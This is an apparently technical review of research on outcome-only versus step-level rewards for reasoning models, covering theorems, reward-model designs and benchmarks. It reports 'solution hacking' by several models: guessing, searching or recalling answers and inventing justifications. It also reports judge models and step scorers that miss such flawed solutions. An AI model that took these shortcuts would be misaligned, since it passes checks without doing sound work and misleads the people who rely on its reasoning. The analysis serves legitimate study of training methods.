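In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) checked 3,528 solutions by eleven models for "solution hacking", in which a model replaces the essential step of a problem with a search, a guess or a recalled formula. The problems were hard ones in mathematics, physics and chemistry, from competitions and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Among correct answers, the share of hacked solutions was 8.2% for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, 21.0% for GPT-5.5, 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1%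 for the older GPT-4.1.

A hacked solution can contain only valid steps. In Ren and colleagues' main example, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimates their size, tests nearby numbers and multiplies primes until the product matches. They count this as a hack because it avoids the intended derivation. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves that the answer is right.

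The measurements also depend on a panel of up to three judge models. Compared with human experts, the panel missed 39% of hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds. At those error rates, though, the panel undercounts hacks only if their true share is above about 30%, because below that false alarms outnumber misses. The panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so its false-alarm rate clearly varies, and the measured hack rate for any one model could be too high or too low.

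We can use the same data to roughly estimate the value gap in current models. The published accuracies and hacking rates let us calculate how often each model was correct with and without a shortcut.

| Model | Correct with a shortcut | Correct without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 46% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43% | 42% |
| Kimi-K3 | 42% | 48% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 26% | 47% |
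| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 14% |

Shortcuts succeeded about as often as other methods for some models, and about half as often for others. Judges' errors would make the two columns look more alike than they are. The figures also combine many questions, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same question. If models take shortcuts mainly on the hardest questions, the table understates how well shortcuts do compared with other methods on those questions.

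Ren and colleagues then told three of the strongest models not to use shortcuts, and allowed them to decline a question. Across the hard problems, the strictest instructions cut accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the questions. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. But on competition mathematics, one version of the instructions raised that share from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could solve some of those problems by legitimate methods that they hadn't used. On the hardest questions, the models mostly had no legitimate method, and there a final-answer reward would give a shortcut positive expected credit even if it worked only occasionally.

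## What do the theorems equating outcome and process supervision prove?

Jia and colleagues prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The theorem is about how many rollouts a learner needs to find a policy with a high total reward. It has consequences for the soundness of the reasoning only if the total reward depends on soundness. A final-answer reward doesn't, so the theorem doesn't show that step grades are unnecessary for discouraging shortcuts.

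### Recovering step rewards from their total

In this setting, a rollout passes through H states, and each action earns a hidden reward. These rewards add up to a total between 0 and 1 for each rollout. The learner has n rollouts collected with a fixed policy, called the data policy, and can't collect more. Outcome supervision reveals only each rollout's total reward.

The learner also has N candidate reward functions, including the true one. It adds up each candidate's step rewards along the recorded rollouts and picks the candidate whose sums are closest to the recorded totals. It can then fill in the missing step rewards and run any algorithm that needs them.

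The learner must judge policies that behave differently from the data policy, which is difficult. Two quantities measure how different they are. Trajectory coverage is the largest ratio between a whole rollout's probability under the new policy and its probability under the data policy. State-action coverage, written C, is the largest such ratio for a single action in a single state.

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between left and right, and the state records only how many choices the policy has made. The data policy chooses at random, while the new policy always goes left. Each left turn is twice as likely under the new policy, so C is 2. But the rollout with 20 left turns is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely.

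The main theorem uses the smaller number. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √( C log(N/δ) / n )

where J is the true expected total reward and Ĵ is the expected total under the fitted reward function. For a given accuracy, the number of rollouts therefore grows in proportion to H³C. In the example, coverage contributes a factor of 2 instead of a million.

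The factor H³ is still large. Jia and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm to outcome rewards and compare the guarantees. If the total reward can grow with the number of steps, the guarantee for the outcome version requires H³ times as many rollouts, or 1,000 times as many for a ten-step task. They leave open whether this gap is unavoidable.

### Why errors can't hide by cancelling

The proof has to rule out reward errors that cancel in the recorded rollouts but not under a new policy. For example, the fitted reward function might be 0.5 too high on one step and 0.5 too low on the next, so that the total reward is right on every recorded rollout. A new policy could then combine two steps that are both too high, and the total would be wrong by 1.

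Shared states prevent this, because what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the rollout reached it. Suppose many recorded rollouts pass through the same state. If the error accumulated before that state were sometimes +0.5 and sometimes −0.5, the same mixture of later errors would follow in both cases, and some totals would be wrong. Since nearly all the fitted totals are right, the accumulated error at a frequently visited state must be nearly the same for every route to it, and the later error must nearly cancel it.

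The data policy rarely visits states where this fails, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often. On a route that avoids such states, each step's error is approximately the change in accumulated error from one state to the next, and these changes add up to almost zero over the whole route. The result, which Jia and colleagues call the change of trajectory measure lemma, is that the average squared error of the total under the new policy is at most H³C times the average under the data policy, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

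The lemma constrains total reward but not the rewards for individual steps. A fitted reward function could score every step into a shared state 0.3 too high and every step out of it 0.3 too low, and still rank all policies correctly because the errors cancel.

### The step rewards need not measure validity

Jia and colleagues motivate process supervision partly by cases in which a model makes a mistake midway and still reaches the correct answer. Their theorem doesn't address this problem, because it only requires the step rewards to add up to the outcome reward. With a final-answer reward, the reward can be zero for every step before the last, and 1 or 0 for the last step depending on the answer. These step rewards add no information beyond the outcome, so a flawed solution that reaches the correct answer gets the same rewards as a sound solution of the same length.

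As with the theorem of He and colleagues, defining the hidden rewards as soundness scores wouldn't help, because an answer checker doesn't measure how many steps are sound.

### In text, the prefix contains the whole history

State-action coverage improves on trajectory coverage only when different histories lead to the same state. This never happens when a model writes token by token, because the state is the prefix, which includes everything written so far. If the policy in the left-or-right example wrote down each choice, the last state would contain the previous 19 choices. Reaching that state and turning left would then be about a million times as likely under the new policy, and state-action coverage would be as large as trajectory coverage.

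Jia and colleagues note this in their analysis of Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They say state-action coverage essentially reduces to trajectory coverage in the usual token-level setup, and they expect the improvement to matter in settings such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state. The same reasoning applies to any method that treats a prefix as a state.

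Trajectory coverage can be good in text. In an earlier example, 41% of the reference policy's rollouts were correct, and 27% were both correct and sound throughout. A policy that samples only from the correct rollouts makes each of them 1/0.41 = 2.4 times as likely, and one that samples only from the correct and sound rollouts makes each 1/0.27 = 3.7 times as likely. The data cover both policies well, so the theorem guarantees good estimates of both with a moderate number of rollouts. But both policies have an expected reward of 1, so accurate estimates give the learner no reason to prefer the sound one.

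### Advantages leave the total unchanged

The second group of theorems concerns step rewards that come from rollouts. Any fixed policy μ continues many times from each prefix, and we record how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues prove that using μ's advantages as step rewards gives the same best policies as the original reward.

The proof uses the performance difference lemma, which they take from Kakade and Langford. For any policies π and μ, the lemma states that

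J(π) − J(μ) = E[ Σₜ A^μ(xₜ, aₜ) ]

where the average is over rollouts from π. In text, this follows from a simple cancellation. Writing a step turns one prefix into the next, so the advantage of the step is μ's success rate after it minus μ's success rate before it. Adding up these changes leaves only the final reward minus μ's success rate on the question. That success rate is the same for every rollout, so subtracting it can't change which policy is best.

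Suppose μ solves a question 40% of the time, and we score three invented rollouts.

| Rollout | μ's success rate before, during and at the end | Advantages | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and correct | 0.4, 0.7, 0.6, 1 | +0.3, −0.1, +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Flawed but correct | 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 1 | −0.3, +0.1, +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Wrong answer | 0.4, 0.7, 0.3, 0 | +0.3, −0.4, −0.3 | −0.4 |

The flawed opening gets a reward of −0.3, which marks it as a bad step for μ. But the rollout later jumps to the correct answer from a prefix where μ would usually fail, and that step gets +0.8. The two correct rollouts have the same total. Using advantages as rewards therefore preserves the tie between policies that always answer correctly, whether or not their reasoning is sound.

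In practice, a trained model has to estimate the advantages. The theorem allows for errors in these estimates, but the possible loss grows with the number of steps and with a coverage ratio that must hold for every policy. For text, that ratio can again be exponentially large.

### Q-values as rewards can select a worse policy

Jia and colleagues also show that using μ's Q-values as step rewards, without subtracting the value of the prefix, can reduce expected reward by at least 1/3. In a restated version of their counterexample, a policy first chooses a hard or an easy method, then carries it out carefully or carelessly. The hard method always works if the policy is careful and never works otherwise. The easy method works 2/3 of the time with care and 1/2 of the time without. The policy μ chooses the hard method and is always careless, so it never succeeds.

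| Route | Success rate | Sum of μ's Q-values | Sum of μ's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Hard, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Easy, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Easy, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy that maximises the sum of Q-values picks the easy method and applies it carefully. It succeeds 2/3 of the time, though a different policy could succeed every time. The advantage sums equal the true success rates because μ's success rate is zero.

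Q-values also reward padding. If μ succeeds 90% of the time from the question, restating the question ten times earns about 9 points, even though each restatement has an advantage of zero. The correct answer earns 1. Setlur and colleagues give a similar example, in which a strong model's Q-values give a trivial step an undeserved bonus.

This doesn't conflict with the policy gradient identity, which also weights steps by Q. In the identity, Q multiplies the gradient of one step's log-probability, so it affects only the choice between that step and the alternatives from the same prefix. The objective is still the final reward. If Q became the reward, each step would also get credit for all the rewards after it, and its multiplier would be

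Q(xₜ, aₜ) + Q(xₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + … + Q(x_H, a_H)

Using Q-values as step rewards counts the chance of the same final success once for every remaining step. A Q-value is the sum of an advantage and the value of the prefix. When the Q-value is used as a multiplier, the prefix value is a baseline and has no average effect. But in a reward, the prefix value also rewards earlier steps for leading to that prefix, so it can change which earlier step the policy prefers.

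### Scoring steps with a separate prover

Setlur and colleagues use advantages to make training more efficient. They call the policy in training the base policy, π, and use a second policy, the prover μ, to measure whether each step makes progress. A step's multiplier is

Q^π + α A^μ

where α sets the strength of the bonus. A separate prover is necessary because the base policy's own advantages would only rescale the gradient that the outcome reward already provides.

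Setlur and colleagues hold the distribution of prefixes fixed when they differentiate the bonus, so each step gets credit only for its own bonus, and a later jump to the answer can't offset an earlier penalty. If each step also got credit for all later bonuses, no prover could help. The expected gradient would have the same direction whatever the prover, because the performance difference lemma implies that a prover's advantages add up to the final reward minus a constant.

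This gives the prover influence but removes the guarantee about the best policy. In the example above, suppose the base policy has learned to be careful but the prover is still careless. The hard method then has a multiplier of 1 + 0, and the easy method has a multiplier of 2/3 + α/2. If α is greater than 2/3, the update favours the easy method, even though it succeeds less often.

Setlur and colleagues therefore ask that the prover's advantages clearly separate the steps the base policy produces, and that they correlate with the base policy's own advantages. The careless prover fails the second requirement. A prover that almost never succeeds fails the first, and so does one that succeeds from almost anywhere, because both give nearly every step an advantage of zero.

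One way to build a prover is to sample K solutions from the base policy and keep the best. If a perfect checker makes the choice, a success rate of p becomes 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose the base policy succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 2% after another.

| K | Prover's success after the better step | After the worse step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| 4 | 34% | 8% | 27 points |
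| 16 | 81% | 28% | 54 points |
| 64 | 99.9% | 73% | 27 points |
| 256 | 100% | 99.4% | 0.6 points |

The gap is widest at moderate K, which fits the finding by Setlur and colleagues that the best provers have K above 1 but not too large. They also report that a prover weaker than the base policy can still improve the base policy, presumably because the prover can distinguish between steps that the base policy handles equally well.

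A best-of-K prover ranks any two steps from the same prefix in the same order as the base policy does, so it would amplify the advantage of a flawed step that succeeds more often. A different model could correct this. In the earlier recall example, the base policy succeeds 80% of the time after the sound step and 95% of the time after the flawed one. A prover that doesn't remember the answer might succeed 70% and 10% of the time. The sound step's multiplier minus the flawed step's is then −0.15 + 0.6α, so the sound step has the larger multiplier if α is above 0.25. But this works only if the prover doesn't share the shortcut, and Setlur and colleagues don't select provers to avoid shared shortcuts.

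They tested the method on Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They trained process advantage verifiers to predict the prover's advantages, using solutions sampled from the prover and new continuations sampled from points partway through those solutions. They compared these verifiers with outcome reward models, which predict whether a complete solution is correct.

| Use | Reported gain in accuracy | Reported gain in efficiency |
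|---|---|---|
| Searching for solutions at test time | More than 8% | 1.5 to 5 times less computation |
| Reinforcement learning | More than 6% | 5 to 6 times fewer samples |

These are large gains, since earlier step scores from automatic labels had improved on outcome models by only 1–2%. The trained policies also solved some hard problems that the starting model couldn't solve even with a very large number of samples. All these measurements concern final answers, so they are good evidence that a prover can speed up learning, but not that the solutions contain fewer flawed steps.

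Advantages help at test time partly because the search compares steps that start from different prefixes. In one example, a step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising prefix, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. A search that keeps the steps with the highest Q-values retains the first and discards the second. Adding advantages to the score can reverse that decision.

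### When the total hides the useful information

The theorem of Jia and colleagues applies to a fixed dataset, but a language model in reinforcement learning generates new rollouts as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies this online case. It gives an algorithm whose data requirement grows polynomially with the number of steps, H, and with coverability, which measures how well the best possible data distribution could cover every policy under consideration. Under the paper's assumptions, the algorithm's guarantee is within roughly a factor of H of the guarantee for a comparable algorithm that sees every step's reward.

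Online learning adds a problem that learning from fixed data with good coverage avoids. The learner's beliefs determine what it tries next, so a wrong belief can keep the learner from collecting the evidence against that belief. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two candidate reward functions for a two-step task in which only the second action matters.

| Reward function | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 | Total with action 1 | Total with action 2 |
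|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A learner that takes action 2 observes a total reward of 0.39, which fits both functions. If it settles on the false one, it concludes that action 2 is better and never tries action 1, so its reward stays 0.01 below the best possible. The paper's algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward function and the estimates of future reward together, preferring optimistic combinations. Under the true function, action 1 yields 0.40, so the learner tries it.

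Chen and colleagues then prove that outcome and step rewards aren't equivalent in general. Their construction hides a direction v, chosen from a large set of directions in d-dimensional space. The learner guesses a direction a. Write s for the inner product of a and v, which is 1 if the guess is right and at most 1 − ε otherwise. The average rewards for the two steps are

first step: [ max(0, s − (1 − ε)) + s + 1 ] / 3

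second step: [ 1 − s ] / 3

The second reward measures how close the guess is, so a learner that sees it can improve its guesses gradually. It needs a number of attempts that grows roughly with d². But when the two rewards are added, the terms containing s alone cancel:

total: [ max(0, s − (1 − ε)) + 2 ] / 3

Every wrong guess now has the same average total, 2/3, and the right guess has 2/3 + ε/3. A learner that sees only totals can't tell whether a wrong guess was close, so it has to try the directions one by one. The set can contain up to (1/(2ε))^(d/2) directions. With ε = 1/3 and d = 100, that is about 640 million, compared with 10,000 for d².

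This doesn't contradict the positive result, because coverability is at least the number of directions. But the same caveat matters for text, where every prefix has its own continuations and coverability can grow exponentially with length.

Ordinary final-answer training differs from this construction because it gives zero reward for every step before the last and has no hidden information to cancel. But the learner observes something similar in both. When a policy almost never solves a problem, nearly every attempt gets the same zero, including one that was sound until the final step. A person who marked the sound steps would add information that identical zeros can't provide, however many there are.

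### A task where valid steps provably win

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove something closer to the claim about soundness. Their result is for the earlier graph task, in which a small transformer has to find the end of the correct chain. The untrained network moves forwards and backwards along arrows, but it also sometimes jumps to the other chain, which is an invalid step because no arrow connects the two. It may later jump back and finish at the correct end, which makes the rollout a flawed positive.

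The proof shows that training removes these jumps when enough questions are easy. After a jump, symmetry makes the two ends about equally likely, so the network succeeds half the time. A valid forward step does better, but only if the network is likely to finish without jumping. Consider a simplified policy that jumps 10% of the time and otherwise moves forwards. If k steps remain after a forward move, it succeeds with probability

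1/2 + 1/2 × 0.9^k

The forward step therefore beats a jump by 1/2 × 0.9^k. The gap is 33 percentage points when the policy starts five steps from the end, but 0.3 points when it starts 50 steps away, because it will then almost certainly jump later whatever it does now. On easy questions, the step values differ enough for the network to learn from them, and what it learns also applies to long chains.

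Let n be the chain length and c the share of training questions that start within a fixed distance of the end. Within a training time proportional to n²/(cε²), the network learns to make each step a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε on any test question. The earlier result that the network barely learns without easy questions applies if every training question starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end.

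The theorem relies on several simplifications:

- Training changes only the attention matrix, one of the network's two weight matrices.
- Updates follow the exact expected gradient in continuous time, without sampling noise.
- At the start, the network treats all points alike, but moves forwards more often than backwards by a fixed margin.
- The network can name only points, and never names the same point twice in a row.
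- For the positive result, training questions are either near the end or far from it, with none in between.

Ran-Milo and colleagues think the last condition is probably an artefact of the proof, and their experiments succeed without it. The main results also hold in further experiments that train both matrices from a random start with sampled rollouts. The assumed initial preference for forward steps is more interesting, because it means training amplifies a valid tendency the network already has.

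They also trained two larger models to solve systems of arithmetic equations, rewarding the final answer and the required format. One was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model. They had first trained the other on worked solutions to simpler versions of the task. The table gives accuracy on the hardest problems, which had a difficulty of 15 for Qwen and 20 for the other model.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Model trained on worked solutions |
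|---|---|---|
| Hardest only | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| All difficulties, including the hardest | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Easier ones only (up to 10 for Qwen, 17 for the other) | 91.6% | 78.7% |

Easy problems clearly helped, even when the team held the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget fixed. Training on very easy problems alone didn't work. Models trained only on the hardest problems still solved about half of them, a much milder failure than the near-total lack of learning in the theorem.

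Ran-Milo and colleagues also examined the reasoning behind correct answers, which most work on these theorems does not do. They used a version of the task in which the relevant variables form a single chain, so a solver can trace the chain back from the target and then compute the values forward. They used a language model to check 100 correct solutions from the trained Qwen model, and it classified 98 as following this procedure.

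This is direct evidence that final-answer training can produce a systematic method, although the evidence depends on the judge's accuracy, and a solution can follow the right procedure and still contain invalid steps. The task also favours sound reasoning. The equations are artificial, so the model is unlikely to remember the answers, and a solver that doesn't trace the chain can't easily tell which values to compute first. Competition problems offer more ways to reach the answer without a valid derivation.

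## Can step scores learned from final answers tell sound steps from flawed ones?

A final-answer reward can't distinguish a sound solution from one that reaches the same correct answer through flawed steps. But a model trained on many graded solutions might learn which kinds of steps usually go wrong, and could then score steps without human labels. Such scores help pick out correct answers and, in some experiments, speed up training. They are much less reliable at finding errors, partly because they estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer, not whether the step is sound, and partly because those estimates are often poor.

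### Step scores from a ratio of probabilities

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, obtain step scores by comparing two language models. One is a fixed reference policy, π_ref. The other, π_φ, starts as a copy of it and learns from complete solutions labelled correct or wrong. The score of a complete response y is

r_φ(y) = β log( π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) )

where β sets the scale. Training adjusts π_φ so that correct responses score higher than wrong ones. It can do this with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of one correct and one wrong response, or with a cross-entropy loss, which converts each score into a predicted probability of being correct.

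The probability of a response is the product of its step probabilities, so r_φ(y) is a sum with one term per step. Call the sum of the first t terms qₜ:

qₜ = Σ β log( π_φ(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_ref(aᵢ | xᵢ) ), for i from 1 to t

At the end of the response, qₜ is r_φ(y). To see what it means earlier on, consider every way in which the reference policy could finish the response after step t. For each finished response, e raised to the power r_φ(y)/β is just π_φ(y)/π_ref(y), and this ratio splits into a part for the text so far and a part for the continuation:

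π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) = exp(qₜ/β) × π_φ(continuation) / π_ref(continuation)

Now average over the reference policy's continuations. This multiplies the last fraction by π_ref(continuation) and adds up the results, which leaves the sum of π_φ(continuation) over all continuations. That sum is 1, so

qₜ = β log E[ exp( r_φ(y)/β ) ]

where E is the average over continuations sampled from the reference policy. The right-hand side is a soft average of the final score: exponentiate, average, then take the logarithm. The score of a single step is qₜ − qₜ₋₁, the change in this soft average, much like the advantages that Setlur and colleagues use as step rewards.

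Yuan and colleagues credit the idea to *From r to Q∗* (2024), in which Rafailov and colleagues showed that a model trained with DPO implicitly learns a Q-function. The newer proof extends this to any training objective in which the reward is written as a log-ratio.

The proof is an identity that holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It links the step scores to the learned score r_φ, and says nothing about whether r_φ matches the true outcomes. If it does match them, up to a constant, then the step scores measure changes in the reference policy's chance of success. (The constant is unavoidable, because q₀ is zero and so the soft average over all responses must be zero too. It cancels when we subtract one soft average from the next.)

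### A number for a step

Suppose the learned score equals the true reward of 1 or 0, up to that constant, and β is 1. If the reference policy's chance of success is p, the soft average is

log( 1 − p + p e )

The formula gives 0.42 when the chance of success, p, is 0.3 and 0.86 when p is 0.8, so a step that raises p from 0.3 to 0.8 scores about +0.45. The formula doesn't depend on whether the step is valid. A flawed step that leads the policy to recall the answer, raising p from 0.3 to 0.95, scores +0.55.

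Yuan and colleagues prove that the soft average lies between the ordinary average and the best reward that any continuation could earn. It approaches the ordinary average when the scale β is very large and the best reward when β is close to zero. Their experiments use β = 0.05.

| Chance of success | Soft average, very large β | β = 1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.65 |
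| 30% | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

At β = 0.05, a step that raises the chance of success from 30% to 80% scores only +0.05, while a step that lowers it from 0.1% to zero scores −0.65. An ideal scorer with this setting would mainly penalise steps that make success impossible, and would give a comparatively small penalty to a flaw that the policy can occasionally repair.

### Choosing among finished answers

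Yuan and colleagues trained their scorers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They tested the scorers by best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions and the scorer picks one. Each solution's score was its lowest step score. Three models wrote solutions to 500 competition problems, and the table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

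| How the answer was selected | Mistral 7B, N = 64 | Llama 8B, N = 64 | Llama 70B, N = 64 | Average over N = 4, 16, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, one attempt | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Starting model's own probabilities | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |
| Scorer trained on Math-Shepherd labels | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |

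The cross-entropy version of the implicit PRM did slightly better than the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd labels (explained below), which require many extra rollouts. It also needed only about 1/39 as much computation for data and training.

More than half of the best scorer's gain came without outcome training. Scoring with the starting model's probabilities raised the average from 39.1 to 45.8, and DPO training added 4.6 points. Likely-looking solutions are more often correct, so a scorer can do reasonably well at this task without checking any step.

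The learned scores also seem to be far from the ideal ones. If r_φ equalled the true reward up to a constant, π_φ would be the optimum of the penalised objective in the earlier section on reference penalties, with c = β. At β = 0.05, its odds of a correct answer would be e²⁰, or about 485 million, times the reference policy's odds, so π_φ would itself solve practically every problem that the reference policy sometimes solves. But the DPO version solved only 25.8% of the 500 problems, compared with 45.2% for the starting model. It had moved probability towards wrong solutions, and so gave many of them scores that were too high. The scores were still good enough to rank solutions that other models wrote. Yuan and colleagues describe this as an unexpected trade-off between scoring and solving.

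They also tried adding step labels in a second stage of training, which raised the scores of steps with positive Math-Shepherd labels and lowered the scores of the others. The average, recalculated from the individual results, fell from 50.4 to 50.1. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because these labels are noisy and their training method may not have been the best one. Another reason for caution is that Math-Shepherd labels also come from final answers, so the experiment added a second estimate of step value instead of new information, such as human judgments of validity.

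### Updating the scores during training

A fixed scorer becomes less reliable as the policy learns to write things that the scorer has never seen. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid this by training the scorer along with the policy. They call the method PRIME. Both models start from the same fine-tuned model, and each round has four stages:

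1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 questions, and a checker grades the answers.
2. The scorer assigns a score to every token.
3. The scorer trains on the same responses, using only the grades.
4. The policy trains on the grades and the token scores together.

After 240 training steps, PRIME raised average accuracy on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks from 28.8% to 41.0%, while the same algorithm with only outcome rewards reached 36.9%. PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, and each step took about 28% longer, so it was roughly twice as fast overall. A scorer trained only beforehand, on 500,000 extra responses, started out accurate but got steadily worse during the run, while scorers that kept training alongside the model improved.

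Later results are less clear. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared PRIME with GRPO on four small models. PRIME's average accuracy was 0.7 and 0.9 points higher on the two Qwen models, but 0.3 and 0.6 points lower on the two Llama models. These runs trained only a small set of added weights, and differences this small could be due to chance.

The gains don't have to come from better credit for individual steps. In a simple version of PRIME that Cui and colleagues also tested, without discounting, the multiplier for step t is the outcome reward plus the scores of that step and all later ones. The later scores add up to the whole response's score minus the part already earned, so the multiplier is

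r(y) + r_φ(y) − qₜ₋₁

The last term depends only on the prefix, so it is a baseline and doesn't change the average gradient. Before clipping, the average update is therefore the same as if every step had the same multiplier, r(y) + r_φ(y). The default version also subtracts an average token score for each remaining token, so its multiplier also depends on length. The step scores reduce noise and add a learned score for the whole response.

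The learned score can separate two correct rollouts, which the outcome reward can't do. The false rule about diagonals in the pentagon example leads to wrong answers on every other polygon. A scorer trained on many polygon questions might therefore give the rule a low score on the pentagon question too, even though it gives the right answer there. This is probably the strongest argument for learned scores, but it depends on the scorer mispredicting the outcome. If it predicted every outcome perfectly, all correct rollouts to a question would get the same r_φ. And if a shortcut works on many questions, such as recalling the answer and inventing a justification, the scorer will learn to score it highly.

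Cui and colleagues mention spurious solutions as a problem with outcome rewards, but their experiments don't measure whether PRIME reduces them. They assess the scorer by whether it ranks a correct response above a wrong one, which doesn't test its scores for individual steps.

Some methods don't weight all step scores equally. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, points out that adding up imperfect step scores accumulates their errors, and that a policy can exploit steps that score too highly. It describes a method called PURE that puts most of the weight on the lowest-scoring step. This can separate rollouts whose scores have the same sum. In the earlier table of advantages, the sound rollout and the flawed positive both add up to +0.6, but their lowest scores are −0.1 and −0.3, so the sound rollout ranks higher. The method fails if the flawed step raises the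 chance of success, because that step then doesn't get a low score.

### Labels from sampled continuations

An explicit PRM learns from a label for each step. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), by Wang and colleagues, produces these labels automatically by having a model complete the solution several times from each step. A soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, while a hard label is 1 if any of them do. Labeling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step takes 80 extra completions.

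Hard labels can be badly wrong about soundness, as a calculation for eight completions shows.

| Step | Chance of success from here | Chance of a hard label of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, but the model rarely solves the problem | 5% | 34% |
| Flawed, sometimes repaired later | 30% | 94% |
| Flawed, followed by a recalled answer | 95% | Almost 100% |

Sampling 64 completions would raise the sound step's chance of getting a label of 1 to about 96%, but both flawed steps would then get that label practically every time. Soft labels avoid the exaggeration, but they rank the three steps in the wrong order, however many completions the program samples.

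Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at Alibaba's Qwen team argue in *ProcessBench* that such labels depend heavily on the model that writes the completions, so they may not apply to steps written by another model. They also point out that models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, which makes the labels less reliable, particularly on hard problems. They needed human judgments to show how often this happens.

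### What human annotators found

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and one of these models divided them into steps of similar size. The team then chose equal numbers of solutions with correct and wrong final answers. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first error in each solution, or marked the solution as free of errors. They looked for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, and missing conditions or justifications.

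Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, and the team discarded the solution unless three of the five agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions. The annotators could see a reference solution, because even they found some steps hard to judge without knowing how to solve the problem.

The first column of figures gives the share of solutions with correct final answers that contained an error. The other columns show how well three step scorers found the first error. Two were trained on continuation labels (RLHFlow's method roughly follows Math-Shepherd's), and the third was trained on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The scores are F1, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on error-free ones, so a scorer that never reports an error gets zero.

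| Problem set | Correct answers with an error | Math-Shepherd 7B | RLHFlow 8B, Mistral data | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 47.9 | 50.4 | 68.2 |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 29.5 | 33.4 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 24.8 | 13.8 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% | 23.8 | 15.8 | 44.3 |
| Average F1 | | 31.5 | 28.4 | 56.5 |

Flawed positives were rare on easy problems and made up half of the correct answers on the hardest ones. The exact shares depend on the models, all from 2024 or earlier, and on a grading standard that counts missing justifications as flaws. Including the discarded solutions could also have changed them. But the share rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, which matches what Ding and colleagues found.

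The scorer trained on human labels did much better than the other two, and its lead was largest on the competition and olympiad problems. Part of the gap may be due to the underlying models, since the human-labelled scorer started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. But a 7B scorer from the company Skywork, built on the same model family, averaged 42.1, which is still 14 points below the human-labelled scorer.

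General language models could also find errors when asked to review a solution step by step. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9, well above every dedicated scorer in the test. A model that works through each step before judging it can check the logic directly, whereas a scorer that outputs a number immediately must rely more on how the step looks.

Lightman and colleagues had already made a more controlled comparison in 2023. They trained a large scorer on human step labels and used it in place of annotators. They then trained small scorers on three kinds of label. The first gave each solution a single label based on whether its final answer was correct. The second also gave one label per solution, but rejected solutions in which the large scorer found a mistake, even if the answer was right. The third labelled every step. They tested how well the small scorers selected correct solutions from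 a large sample.

Rejecting solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning worked better than checking only the final answer, and step labels worked better than both. So labeling these flawed solutions as correct in training makes a scorer worse even at choosing correct answers, and much of the benefit of step labels comes from showing where a solution goes wrong.

### Selecting well while locating errors badly

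Gao and colleagues tested the implicit PRM on ProcessBench and got poor results. The version trained from Qwen3-0.6B averaged 23.8 when each step was scored in the original way, on everything up to the end of that step. Scoring only the tokens within each step raised the average to 25.4.

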